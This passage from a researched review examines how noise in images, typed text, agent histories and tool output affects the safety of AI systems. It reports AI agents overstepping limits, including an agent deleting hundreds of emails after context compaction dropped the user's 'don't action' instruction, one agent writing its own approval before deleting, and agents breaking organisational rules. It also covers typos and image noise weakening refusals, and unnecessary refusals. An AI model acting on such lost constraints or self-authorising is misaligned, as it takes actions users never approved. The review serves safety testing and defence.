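*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that refusals weakened when images were degraded but the text was still legible, and that separating transcription from the safety check helped.

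### Safety training with noisy images

To reduce the effect of noise, Wang, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary questions. They added Gaussian noise of varying strength to 70% of the training images and changed only the part of each model that processes images. This took about three hours on one GPU. The table shows the share of toxic responses before and after training, and a 0-to-100 score for helpfulness on clean images.

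| Model | Clean, before | Noisy, before | Clean, after | Noisy, after | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 57.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% | 59.9 → 56.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 57.7% | 60.1% | 43.6% | 42.3% | 33.0 → 30.3 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 44.1% | 16.0% | 16.5% | 26.7 → 26.9 |

Toxic responses to clean images fell nearly as much as those to noisy ones, so most of the improvement probably came from the safety examples. The benefit of the added noise should show up as a smaller gap between clean and noisy images. This gap shrank from 9.3 to 0.5 points for MiniGPT-4 and from 6.7 to 4.6 for InternVL2, and disappeared for LLaVA.

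Training InternVL2 on VLGuard, an older safety dataset, lowered the rate to 27.7% on clean images but only to 39.9% on noisy ones, so the gap grew from 6.7 to 12.2 points. A developer who tested only clean images would have concluded that VLGuard made the model slightly safer than the new training did. This is the pattern to expect from mismatched generalization, although the datasets differ in more than the noise, and VLGuard did not widen the gap in the other two models.

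Wang and colleagues trained and tested with the same kind of random noise. Belinkov and Bisk's results on misspellings suggest that such training may not help much with motion blur or a dirty lens.

According to *DUAL-Bench* (2025), aggressive safety training can also lead models to refuse harmless requests when background noise in an image resembles artefacts in the training pictures. The training set should therefore include many noisy pictures with harmless questions, and the test should count unnecessary refusals.

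### What the remedies cost

Transcribing the page first produces a text that a person or a safety filter can check before the model answers. But if a vision-language model writes the transcript and invents a dose, a filter will not detect the error. Transcription also adds a processing step and can lose details such as a strikethrough. It may improve the answers, though. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 73.5% of questions correctly from OCR text and 52.9% from images of the retrieved pages. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between text and images with an older model.

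Confidence scores could show which words to check. The obvious score is the probability the model assigns to each token, but Gardella and colleagues leave open whether invented text tends to have low probabilities. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) proposes using the model's internal states to decide when the model should abstain.

As with the classifier for GPT-4o's voice, even a good score causes many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a system misreads 1% of 10,000 doses, and the score flags 80% of the misread doses and 5% of the correct ones. Staff then have to check 575 doses to find 80 errors, and 20 errors get through. Staff can also find doubtful passages by comparing the output of two different programs, since models tend to invent different words for the same smudge. This roughly doubles the computation and misses errors that both programs make.

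Training can teach a model to leave gaps for illegible characters. In one study, He and colleagues rewarded a small version of Qwen2.5-VL for transcribing recognisable characters and leaving a space for the others. The trained model averaged 58.1 on their benchmark, against 30.2 for GPT-4o, and did about as well as before on ordinary OCR tests. The gain over the untrained model is uncertain, because the published results list identical scores for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, which is probably a mistake. The training also requires images where the developer knows which characters are still recognisable.

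Some developers instead want models to use context to guess at unclear text. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, trained a model to do this with blurred or very small text, with smart glasses as one intended use. The model did better than much larger ones on text of 20 pixels or less. A good guess at a street sign is useful, but a pharmacy would want the same model to leave a gap where text is unclear. The paper's benchmark of 8,398 images from real videos could also help testers check whether artificial blur is realistic.

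Asking for a better scan is the only one of these remedies that can recover what the picture lost. It costs the user time, and it fails if the paper itself has faded. If q is the chance that the current reading is wrong, H the harm of acting on a wrong reading, and R the cost of a new scan, the system should ask when

q × H > R,

provided that the new scan is likely to be readable. If a wrong dose is 10,000 times as bad as the nuisance of taking another photo, the system should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 0.01%. Someone photographing a prescription with a phone can take another picture in seconds. When a hospital processes old records overnight, nobody is there to ask, and the doubtful pages have to wait until a person can look at the originals.

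## Misspelt, garbled and nearly empty text

Typed text reaches a language model without passing through a microphone or scanner, so the model receives exactly the characters the user typed. The amount of meaning in those characters varies widely. Two swapped letters in a long message usually leave its meaning intact, missing words can remove much of it, and a message consisting of a single full stop has no meaning.

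### Typing errors in harmful requests

Zinjad and colleagues tested several open-source models with a wide range of realistic changes to harmful requests. They found that typos and paraphrases can cause refusals as well as prevent them, and concluded that current safety training is fragile and depends on context.

If a model refuses a borderline request about half the time, a typo or almost any other small change to the text can make it more or less likely to refuse. If it nearly always refuses a request, a change can only make it more likely to comply. The mix of lost and added refusals that a test finds therefore depends partly on which requests the tester chose. A test with blatantly harmful requests will mostly find lost refusals, while one with borderline requests will find both.

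A developer who wants to measure the effect of noise should also count paraphrases separately, because they contain no error.

### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose a model complies with 60 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses the other 940. A tester then resends all 1,000 requests, first unchanged, then with light typing errors, then with heavy ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

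| Second run (invented numbers) | Refusal became compliance | Compliance became refusal | Total complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| Light typing errors | 24 | 16 | 68 |
| Heavy typing errors | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Heavy typing errors did not change the total, but 60 responses changed, compared with 28 when the requests stayed the same, and the number of lost refusals more than doubled. The total might have stayed level because the model could no longer interpret some requests it used to answer, in which case the safety would be accidental.

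Whether typing errors change the overall rate of compliance is a separate question, and the usual tool for it is McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs in which nothing changed. If the errors had no effect on the rate, each changed pair would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b changes to compliance and c changes to refusal, where b is the larger number, the p-value is

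p = 2 × P(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½).

For the light errors, b is 24 and c is 16, so p is about 27%. The rise from 60 to 68 could easily be chance. With four times as many requests and the same proportions, b and c would be 96 and 64, and p would fall to about 1.4%.

For the heavy errors, the two counts are equal, so the test detects no difference, no matter how many responses changed. Only rerunning the unchanged requests shows that the model became less stable.

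David and colleagues found 15 changes to compliance and 12 to refusal in their typing experiment. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.7, so their data provide no evidence that typing damage raised or lowered the overall compliance rate.

*SafeStart* (2026) reports its results in this way, although it studies a change to the model rather than the input. Some models process each token with several components called experts, and an operator can save computation by using fewer of them. When one model used four experts instead of eight, its rate of harmful answers doubled from 1.27% to 2.54%. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109), with eight answers changing for the worse and two for the better. Rerunning the unchanged model produced one change in each direction.

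With only two experts, 147 responses changed for the worse and four for the better. Even this result needs careful interpretation, because the increase was 30.3 percentage points according to the model that graded the answers but 1.5 according to a second grader, and 67 of the 147 responses were degenerate text. A tester should read a sample of the changed responses before reporting their number.

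Some tests start only from requests that the model refused, and look for versions that it answers. This design can't detect changes towards refusal, and it counts chance changes as effects of noise. In the invented example, such a tester would report that light typing errors turned 24 of 940 refusals (2.6%) into answers, but 14 of the 940 would have changed on a second try even without the errors.

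### Messy messages from patients

Typing errors can also change the answer to a harmless request, and in medicine the new answer may be dangerous. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied this with 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed these texts in nine ways that should not affect the medical advice. For typing errors, they inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions. For messy spacing, they inserted one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. A language model rewrote some messages in a more "colourful" tone, with exclamations and words such as "really".

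Four models answered each message three times: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised for medicine. The smaller Llama then extracted from each answer whether the patient should manage the problem at home, should visit a clinician, and needed a resource such as a lab test. The main measure is the share of cases in which the recommendation changed,

(1/n) Σ 1[T_b ≠ T_p],

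where T_b is the recommendation for the original message, T_p the one for the altered message, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because the models' answers vary between runs, the researchers subtracted the rate at which recommendations changed when they simply sampled the original message again.

The table shows what remained, in percentage points. The errors are cases where the recommendation moved towards less care even though clinicians had judged that the patient needed it.

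| Change to the message | Home care: any change | Home care: errors towards less care | Visit: any change | Visit: errors towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tone had the largest effect. This is a little easier to understand than the effect of extra spaces, because a doctor might also draw conclusions from how upset a patient sounds. Extra spaces should carry no information, yet they led to more errors on the side of too little care than typos did.

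In the paper's results, increases of about 7 to 9% are for changed recommendations in either direction, but MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes an increase of that size in suggestions that patients manage at home, for all nine kinds of change to the text. For typing errors, changes towards home care rose by 0.96 percentage points, with an uncertainty of ±2.64. If this rate and the rate for changes in either direction are both shares of all cases, as their definitions indicate, about six of the seven additional points were changes towards more care. For extra spaces, more than half of the additional changes were towards home care.

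Gourabathina and colleagues also found that errors recommending too little care became more common, although the overall accuracy of the recommendations did not change. A clinic that tested only overall accuracy would have missed this increase. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

Two problems weaken the result for typing errors. The errors were random, and the published example, which contains "pastV feWw days", looks more like the output of a faulty program than the typing of a hurried patient. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the models' random sampling turned off, but the reported results conflict. According to the text, recommendations changed in 24% of cases on average, against an assumed baseline of zero. The table lists a baseline of 24% and rates of 24.2 to 24.8% for typing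 errors, so the effect was either very large or close to zero, depending on which is correct.

In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 cases based mostly on exam questions. They received each case as a written description, as a conversation with a simulated patient, or as a summary of that conversation. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points. However, all seven kinds of change in this experiment, including converting the text to lower case, lowered it by 5 to 9 points. Such similar effects from such different changes are surprising, and something else may have differed between the original and altered runs. Rerunning the original cases would help rule this out.

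### Later medical studies

The same group has since repeated its work on tone and gender, but without typing errors in the text. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students. The models' recommendations were more sensitive to tone and gender than the students', and the models suggested home care much less often than the students did.

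*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o, with ten physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). A colourful tone lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the messages often made this worse. The later study therefore supports the claim that irrelevant features of a message change medical advice. However, its typical error was too much care, while the 2025 paper had emphasised too little care.

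A change of tone might alter a patient's meaning, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. Averaged over four kinds of change to tone or gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' own accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers had selected the cases for that stability, so this does not show that physicians are more robust. The same check suits typing errors, because if several people give the same answer to a misspelt message as to the original, a model should too.

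The closest independent test of typing errors is more reassuring. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model, on classifying the emotion in tweets, classifying medical abstracts, and answering questions about medical notes. They damaged the text with typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, and missing words, each at three levels. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations of task, model, measure and damage. It fell by more than half in 15 combinations, 12 of them with the GPT model.

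Missing words did the most harm and typing errors the least, even though the heaviest typing damage was nominally 50%, far above the 3% in the earlier study. This fits the idea that losing meaning matters more than the number of wrong characters. A reader can usually recover "diabetes" from "diabtes", but not a missing word.

These results contradict the earlier ones less directly than they seem to, because Joshi and colleagues measured only average performance, and classifying an abstract is a different task from advising a patient whether to stay at home. For now, there is decent evidence that tone affects medical advice, but only weak evidence that ordinary typing errors make it more dangerous.

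A developer can remove some of this noise before the model receives the message. Collapsing repeated spaces and blank lines is simple and nearly always safe, except in code or tables. Automatic spelling correction is riskier, because it may replace an unusual drug name with a more common one. A test of such a fix should send the model the original, damaged and corrected versions of each message, to check whether the correction restores the advice the model gave for the original or introduces new errors.

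### What models write when the input says almost nothing

Unlike a deliberate code, random garbling permanently destroys some of the information in a text. In the extreme case, the model receives a message with no request. This happens when somebody presses Enter too early, or when a speech recogniser turns a cough into a lone full stop or the word "so".

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied what models write after almost empty input. They used 36 short openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." Some were only punctuation marks. Sixteen open models from four families each produced 16,000 texts.

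The researchers also left out the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a user's message and marks where the message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Without the template, a model continues the text as it would any document.

The most common subjects differed between model families. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open family, wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. A language model assigned these labels, but two others gave similar results on a sample.

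Some of the texts got stuck in loops. Kwon and Zou counted a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. Of all texts, 6.8% were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of loops continued until the text reached its length limit. Loops began after about 3,000 characters on average in DeepSeek's texts and nearly 7,000 in those from GPT-OSS, so a test that cuts off answers after a few hundred words would miss most of them.

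The repeated phrases sometimes included links to personal accounts on Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. Kwon and Zou searched for such accounts and email addresses, and estimated their frequency at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links did not work or were invented, but one Llama text contained links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that were accessible in January 2026, so somebody who had nothing to do with the conversation could appear in its output.

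Like Whisper when it transcribes silence as "thank you", the model falls back on likely text, but its output varies much more. A developer who switches to another model has to test for this behaviour again.

These rates do not apply to deployed assistants, because the chat template changes the models' behaviour. When Kwon and Zou put their openings inside a standard template, the models often asked what the user meant, which is the response one would want to an accidental message. After "Let's think step by step.", for example, a model might ask what the user would like to think through. Kwon and Zou attribute this to the later training that teaches models to understand what users want. They did not test closed models, whose providers may add further instructions and filters.

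The experiment is still relevant to companies that run open models themselves, since a faulty template could bring back some of the raw behaviour. To check for this, a developer can send blank messages, single punctuation marks and unfinished phrases through the complete product, both at the start of a conversation and in the middle of one. Counting requests for clarification, invented tasks, loops and personal details separately is useful. For an agent with tools, the most important count is how often it acts on a message that contains no request. For example, it may treat a stray full stop in the middle of a long task as permission to continue.

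### The Gemini homework reply

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student in Michigan to die. The student had been using it for homework about ageing, and had just pasted in quiz questions mixed with fragments of the web page's formatting. The pasted text contained no provocation. Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar output.

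Some people suspected that the messy formatting caused the reply. This is possible, because the fragments made the message unlike a normal question. Google called the reply nonsensical, which neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

The transcript also doesn't show whether the messy text caused the reply. Homework pasted from a website often contains stray formatting. If half of all pasted homework is messy, about half of the abusive replies to pasted homework will follow messy text even if the mess has no effect. People also share the one shocking reply and not the many ordinary replies to equally messy messages. The conversation's length, its subject, or chance in the model's random sampling might explain the reply just as well.

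Testing the effect of the formatting would mean replaying the whole conversation on the same version of the model, many times with the final message in its original form and many times with it neatly formatted. A grader who did not know which version produced each reply would count all abusive replies, not only those with the same wording. Google replaced that model long ago, so probably only Google could run this test properly.

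The test could require a very large number of runs. Suppose the messy version leads to abuse once in 10,000 runs and the neat version never does. After 60,000 runs of each, the tester would expect about six abusive replies, all to the messy version. If formatting made no difference, all six would come from the same version only 2 × 0.5^6 of the time, or about 3%. Similar rates for both versions would suggest another cause. If neither version produced any abuse in 1,000 runs, the tester would learn that such replies are rare, but almost nothing about the effect of formatting.

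## Truncated histories, summaries and failing tools

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as listing emails. A tool carries it out, and the result is added to the history that the model reads before its next step. Ordinary noise can enter this loop when the software that manages the history leaves out something the user said, or when a tool returns an error, half a page or a wrong value. Because agents act on what they read, either problem can lead to actions the user did not authorise.

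### How an agent keeps its goal and loses its limits

A model's reading limit, its context window, has to hold the instructions, the conversation and every tool result, so an agent that reads hundreds of emails fills it much faster than a person chatting does. When the history gets close to the limit, the software either drops the oldest turns, which is called truncation, or compacts them. If L is the size of the window in tokens and α the fraction that may fill up, compaction starts when

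length of history ≥ α × L.

With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, this happens at about 102,000 tokens. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summaries of histories this long were on average 182 times shorter than the originals, so they had to leave out nearly everything.

Most summaries are meant to let the work continue. Under Anthropic's default compaction prompt, for example, the summary should include the current state, the next steps and anything learned, but the prompt does not mention constraints. A side constraint, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", is easy to lose because the task makes sense without it, whereas an agent whose summary left out the goal would have to ask what to do.

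### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her personal inbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on her Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue told it twice to stop, in different words, then ran to the computer to end the program. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

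The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) reports that Yue admitted a "rookie mistake" in moving from the test inbox to her full one. The full inbox filled the context window and triggered compaction, and the software compressed the part of the chat that contained her instruction. The test inbox presumably never triggered compaction, so more weeks of testing on it would not have helped. A test of an agent has to run long enough for compaction to happen.

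Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's rule in a memory file that compaction does not alter. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", so her longer messages may have failed because of their wording. A stop button that doesn't depend on the model would be safer.

### The inbox experiment

Compaction is a plausible cause, but one incident can't prove it. *Lost in Context Compaction* therefore recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a mailbox of 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions and not to act until told to. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarised it using OpenClaw's prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, which did not authorise deletion.

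The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted at least one afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

The 100 sessions are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be, because they continue from only 20 summaries, each followed by five wordings of "keep going". The absence of deletions before compaction also comes from only 20 runs. If the true deletion rate were 10%, 20 runs would show no deletions 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The 30 sessions with deletions must have come from at least six summaries, so the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

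When the user repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote its own text resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, eventually deleting eight emails. The summaries may have been part of the cause, since at least one changed the task to deleting promotional emails and spam. The delete tool in this experiment required no separate approval. A tool that required the user to press a button first would have prevented all of these deletions, whatever the summary contained.

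### Which constraints survive

To measure the loss more widely, the researchers inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, at the start of histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool-using agents and research agents. They used another model to check whether each summary still contained the constraint, and its results matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived. This is an unweighted average over eight ways of shortening the history and three kinds of history. Results ranged from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product. Two of the eight methods don't write summaries, and both lost nearly all the constraints. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small classifier rates as dispensable.

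GPT-5.4-mini did much better with OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints and preferences. On longer histories of 220,000 tokens, it kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions and 88% in tool-using ones, but only 7% in chats. The chats are a somewhat unfair test because each history joined more than a hundred separate conversations, so a summary could reasonably leave out an instruction from the first conversation as no longer applicable.

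The position of a constraint also affects whether it survives. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of constraints survived in tool-using sessions when they came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. This is a problem because people tend to set limits when they first describe a task. Shortening the history to 50,000 tokens raised the survival rate for constraints at the start to 59%. Summaries grow only slightly as histories get longer. With Anthropic's prompt, the same model wrote an average of 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one of 100,000.

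Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to be retained. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Repeating a constraint also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions.

All of these constraints were added artificially. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, which are reports and requests about software, using the sessions in which coding agents had worked on those issues. The best method kept only 28.6% of these constraints, but with it the model still chose the compliant option in 83% of test questions, compared with 93% when the constraint was placed after the summary. Many of the constraints presumably ask for what a competent programmer would do anyway.

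The real coding sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* lost only a little over a third of such limits. Differences in models, prompts or sessions could explain the gap, so a developer needs to measure the loss in their own product.

### Correcting for compliance by chance

A model can comply with a constraint it has never seen. If the user wants metric units and the model uses them by default, losing the instruction makes no difference. *Lost in Context Compaction* therefore compares four conditions. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b complied in tool-using sessions, in one test where it chose between two answers and another where it wrote freely and could call tools. The second test covers only six of the 15 constraints.

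| What the model received | Two-option question | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 58.5% | 31.8% |
| Summary followed by the constraint | 98.3% | 99.7% |

The corrected measure, called effective retention, is

ER = (c_summary − c_without) / (c_after − c_without),

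where c_summary is compliance after compaction, c_without is compliance when the constraint was never there, and c_after is compliance when the constraint follows the summary. For the two-option questions this gives

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 23.8%.

The corrected figure shows that less than a quarter of the constraints' effect is left, so the raw compliance rate of 58.5% overstates how much they still influence the model.

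The same calculation for the full history with the constraint gives 36%. So in the two-option test, the length of the history had already removed most of the effect, and compaction removed only a little more. In the free responses, however, the full history preserved 63% of the effect and the summary 5.5%, so compaction caused most of the loss. Free responses are probably the better guide because they are closer to what an agent does.

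Effective retention can be above zero even when no constraints survive. The method that deletes dispensable words kept none of the constraints in tool-using sessions, yet its effective retention was 7.5%, so a result of 5.5% is no better than complete loss. The baseline uses the long history, and a model may answer differently after a short one even if neither contains the constraint. A developer could avoid this problem by using a summary of the history without the constraint as the baseline.

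### When an organisation's rules disappear

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested rules that a company might set, such as not emailing anyone outside it or not spending more than $100. Each session began with a rule, continued with unrelated work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. When they had never been given a rule, they carried out the same kind of request in 47% of runs. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5, with 27 runs per model.

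Violations of organisation-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. Models often follow the general norms without being told to, because their training covers them. A company's rule about which region to deploy its software in can't be part of that training, so it has no effect once the summary leaves it out. A safety test that contains only generally harmful requests will miss most of this problem.

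Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. In a follow-up with only organisation-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs after its own summaries and in 53% after DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93% of runs after its own summaries and in 13% after GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries therefore has to test the agent again, even if the agent has not changed.

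Long histories can also weaken instructions without compaction, so Chen checked whether length explained the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs after a summary that omitted it, and in none after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations, though 5,900 tokens is far shorter than the histories in which *Lost in Context Compaction* found an effect of length.

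When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

The 30% here and the 30% in the inbox experiment agree only by coincidence. Chen's user directly asked for the forbidden action, whereas the email user never asked for a deletion, but the email agent had many more steps in which to make one. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, which also depends on how often sessions are long enough and contain a limit that matters. Suppose 5% of sessions reach compaction, 10% of those contain a limit on the agent's actions, and the agent breaks it in 30% of those. The overall rate would be

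0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.15%,

or 1,500 sessions in a million. The first two numbers are invented, but a developer can get them from logs.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summariser to keep every constraint. *Lost in Context Compaction* tested this on the chat histories, and it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for the smaller Qwen3-30B.

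Storing the constraints separately worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attached to the end of the summary. This preserved 90 to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history, and raised compliance to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

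Retention was lowest, at 88%, for constraints on what the agent may do, which are the ones most likely to prevent serious harm. Entries are also never removed from the list, so if a user later lifts a restriction, the model has to work out which of two conflicting instructions applies. A test should include such cases and check how often the small model records a passing remark as a permanent rule.

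Chen's version copies the rule word for word into the history after every compaction, adding about 47 tokens. With this change, no model broke a rule in the main test. The change did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the history. The method needs a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect a preference the user only implied.

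This result looks better than the one from the inbox experiment, where deletions still occurred in 13% of sessions when the constraint was repeated. Chen's agents made a single decision right after the summary, whereas the email agent kept working for many steps, each of which left the reminder further back in the history. Repeating the constraint at intervals, or just before any irreversible action, might help.

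Some software preserves the system message, where developers put their own instructions, and in Chen's tests rules placed there then lost none of their effect. The same rules became much less effective when they came from a user, a memory entry or a tool. Popular tools can do worse than the main test suggests. With the summariser from LangMem, a library for agent memory, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only the most recent messages, DeepSeek-V4 broke it every time. Keeping the oldest turn as well would have preserved the rule, and the method that did so in Chen's comparison had no violations.

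### When tools fail

When a tool fails, the agent lacks information it needs. It may stop and report the problem, invent the missing result, or use another method that the user has not approved. For example, if the tool that lists backups times out, an agent told to free up disk space might delete a folder without knowing whether a copy exists. OpenAI has said that tool failures often induce misalignment, but most benchmarks of unreliable tools measure only whether the agent completes its task.

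The broadest of these is *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which took common kinds of noise from logs of real use and added them to customer-service, delivery and search tasks for 24 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Tool noise did more damage than unclear or contradictory users. On one set of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 72% with noisy users and to 61% with noisy tools. The researchers suggest this is because a model can often guess what a user meant but can't guess the contents of a database it can't read. Complete tool failure was the most harmful kind of noise, while truncated or wordy output did less harm.

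The kinds of noise were natural, but the researchers adjusted the instructions for generating it until it hurt a strong model, o3, as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. The results are therefore closer to the worst case an attacker looks for than to the average that ordinary users experience.

Models with extended reasoning often treated the noise as a meaningful signal and built elaborate explanations around it. This matters for safety because an agent that explains away an error message may go on to act on the explanation. The researchers also propose counting a task as a success only if every step was valid, which would catch an agent that reached the right result in an unacceptable way, but their main results use ordinary task success.

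*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between situations where trying the same tool again works, where the agent has to switch to another tool, and where every route is blocked and the agent should stop and hand the problem to a person. The paper tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. This was a deliberate stress test where each tool call had a 40% chance of failing, within a limit per task, so the size of the drop does not carry over to normal conditions.

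The tasks with every route blocked would be the most useful for safety, but the published success rates exclude them. The graders in the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so an agent that reports "I can't reach the order system" and one that refunds the wrong customer both count as failures. The researchers also chose not to reward stopping during training, since agents might then learn to give up too early.

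Training makes agents better at completing tasks despite noise. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues gradually increased the noise during training and then tested on AgentNoiseBench. On noisy retail tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded 31% of the time before training, 38% after the same kind of training without noise, and 43% after training with noise. The training rewarded completed tasks, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the agent learned safer ways to recover or just became more persistent. A more persistent agent could be more dangerous when the only way left to finish the task is one the user would not allow.

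A developer can turn these benchmarks into safety tests without much change. Each task needs one clean run and one noisy run with simulated tools, and the grader should list every action that changed something, such as a payment, a deletion or a message. The developer can then count the actions outside the user's permission that occur only in the noisy run. The most direct test of whether the agent will stop is to block every legitimate route and leave an unauthorised one open.

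Explicit and silent tool errors should be counted separately. A timeout signals that something is missing, so a reckless guess after one is the agent's mistake. If a tool returns an outdated account balance that looks normal, even a careful agent may act on it, and the remedy is a second check of the data.

### Letting the agent stop

Agents tend to continue unless told to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether permission to quit makes agents safer. They ran 12 models on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model imitates the tools. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to give a delivery person access to a house without making clear which contact they mean.

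The agents worked under three sets of instructions. The baseline did not mention quitting. A simple version told the agent it could quit at any time. A detailed version required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

On average, the simple instructions raised safety by only 0.17, while the detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. With the detailed instructions, the six closed models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. The table shows results for four of the models with the detailed instructions.

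| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks the agent quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

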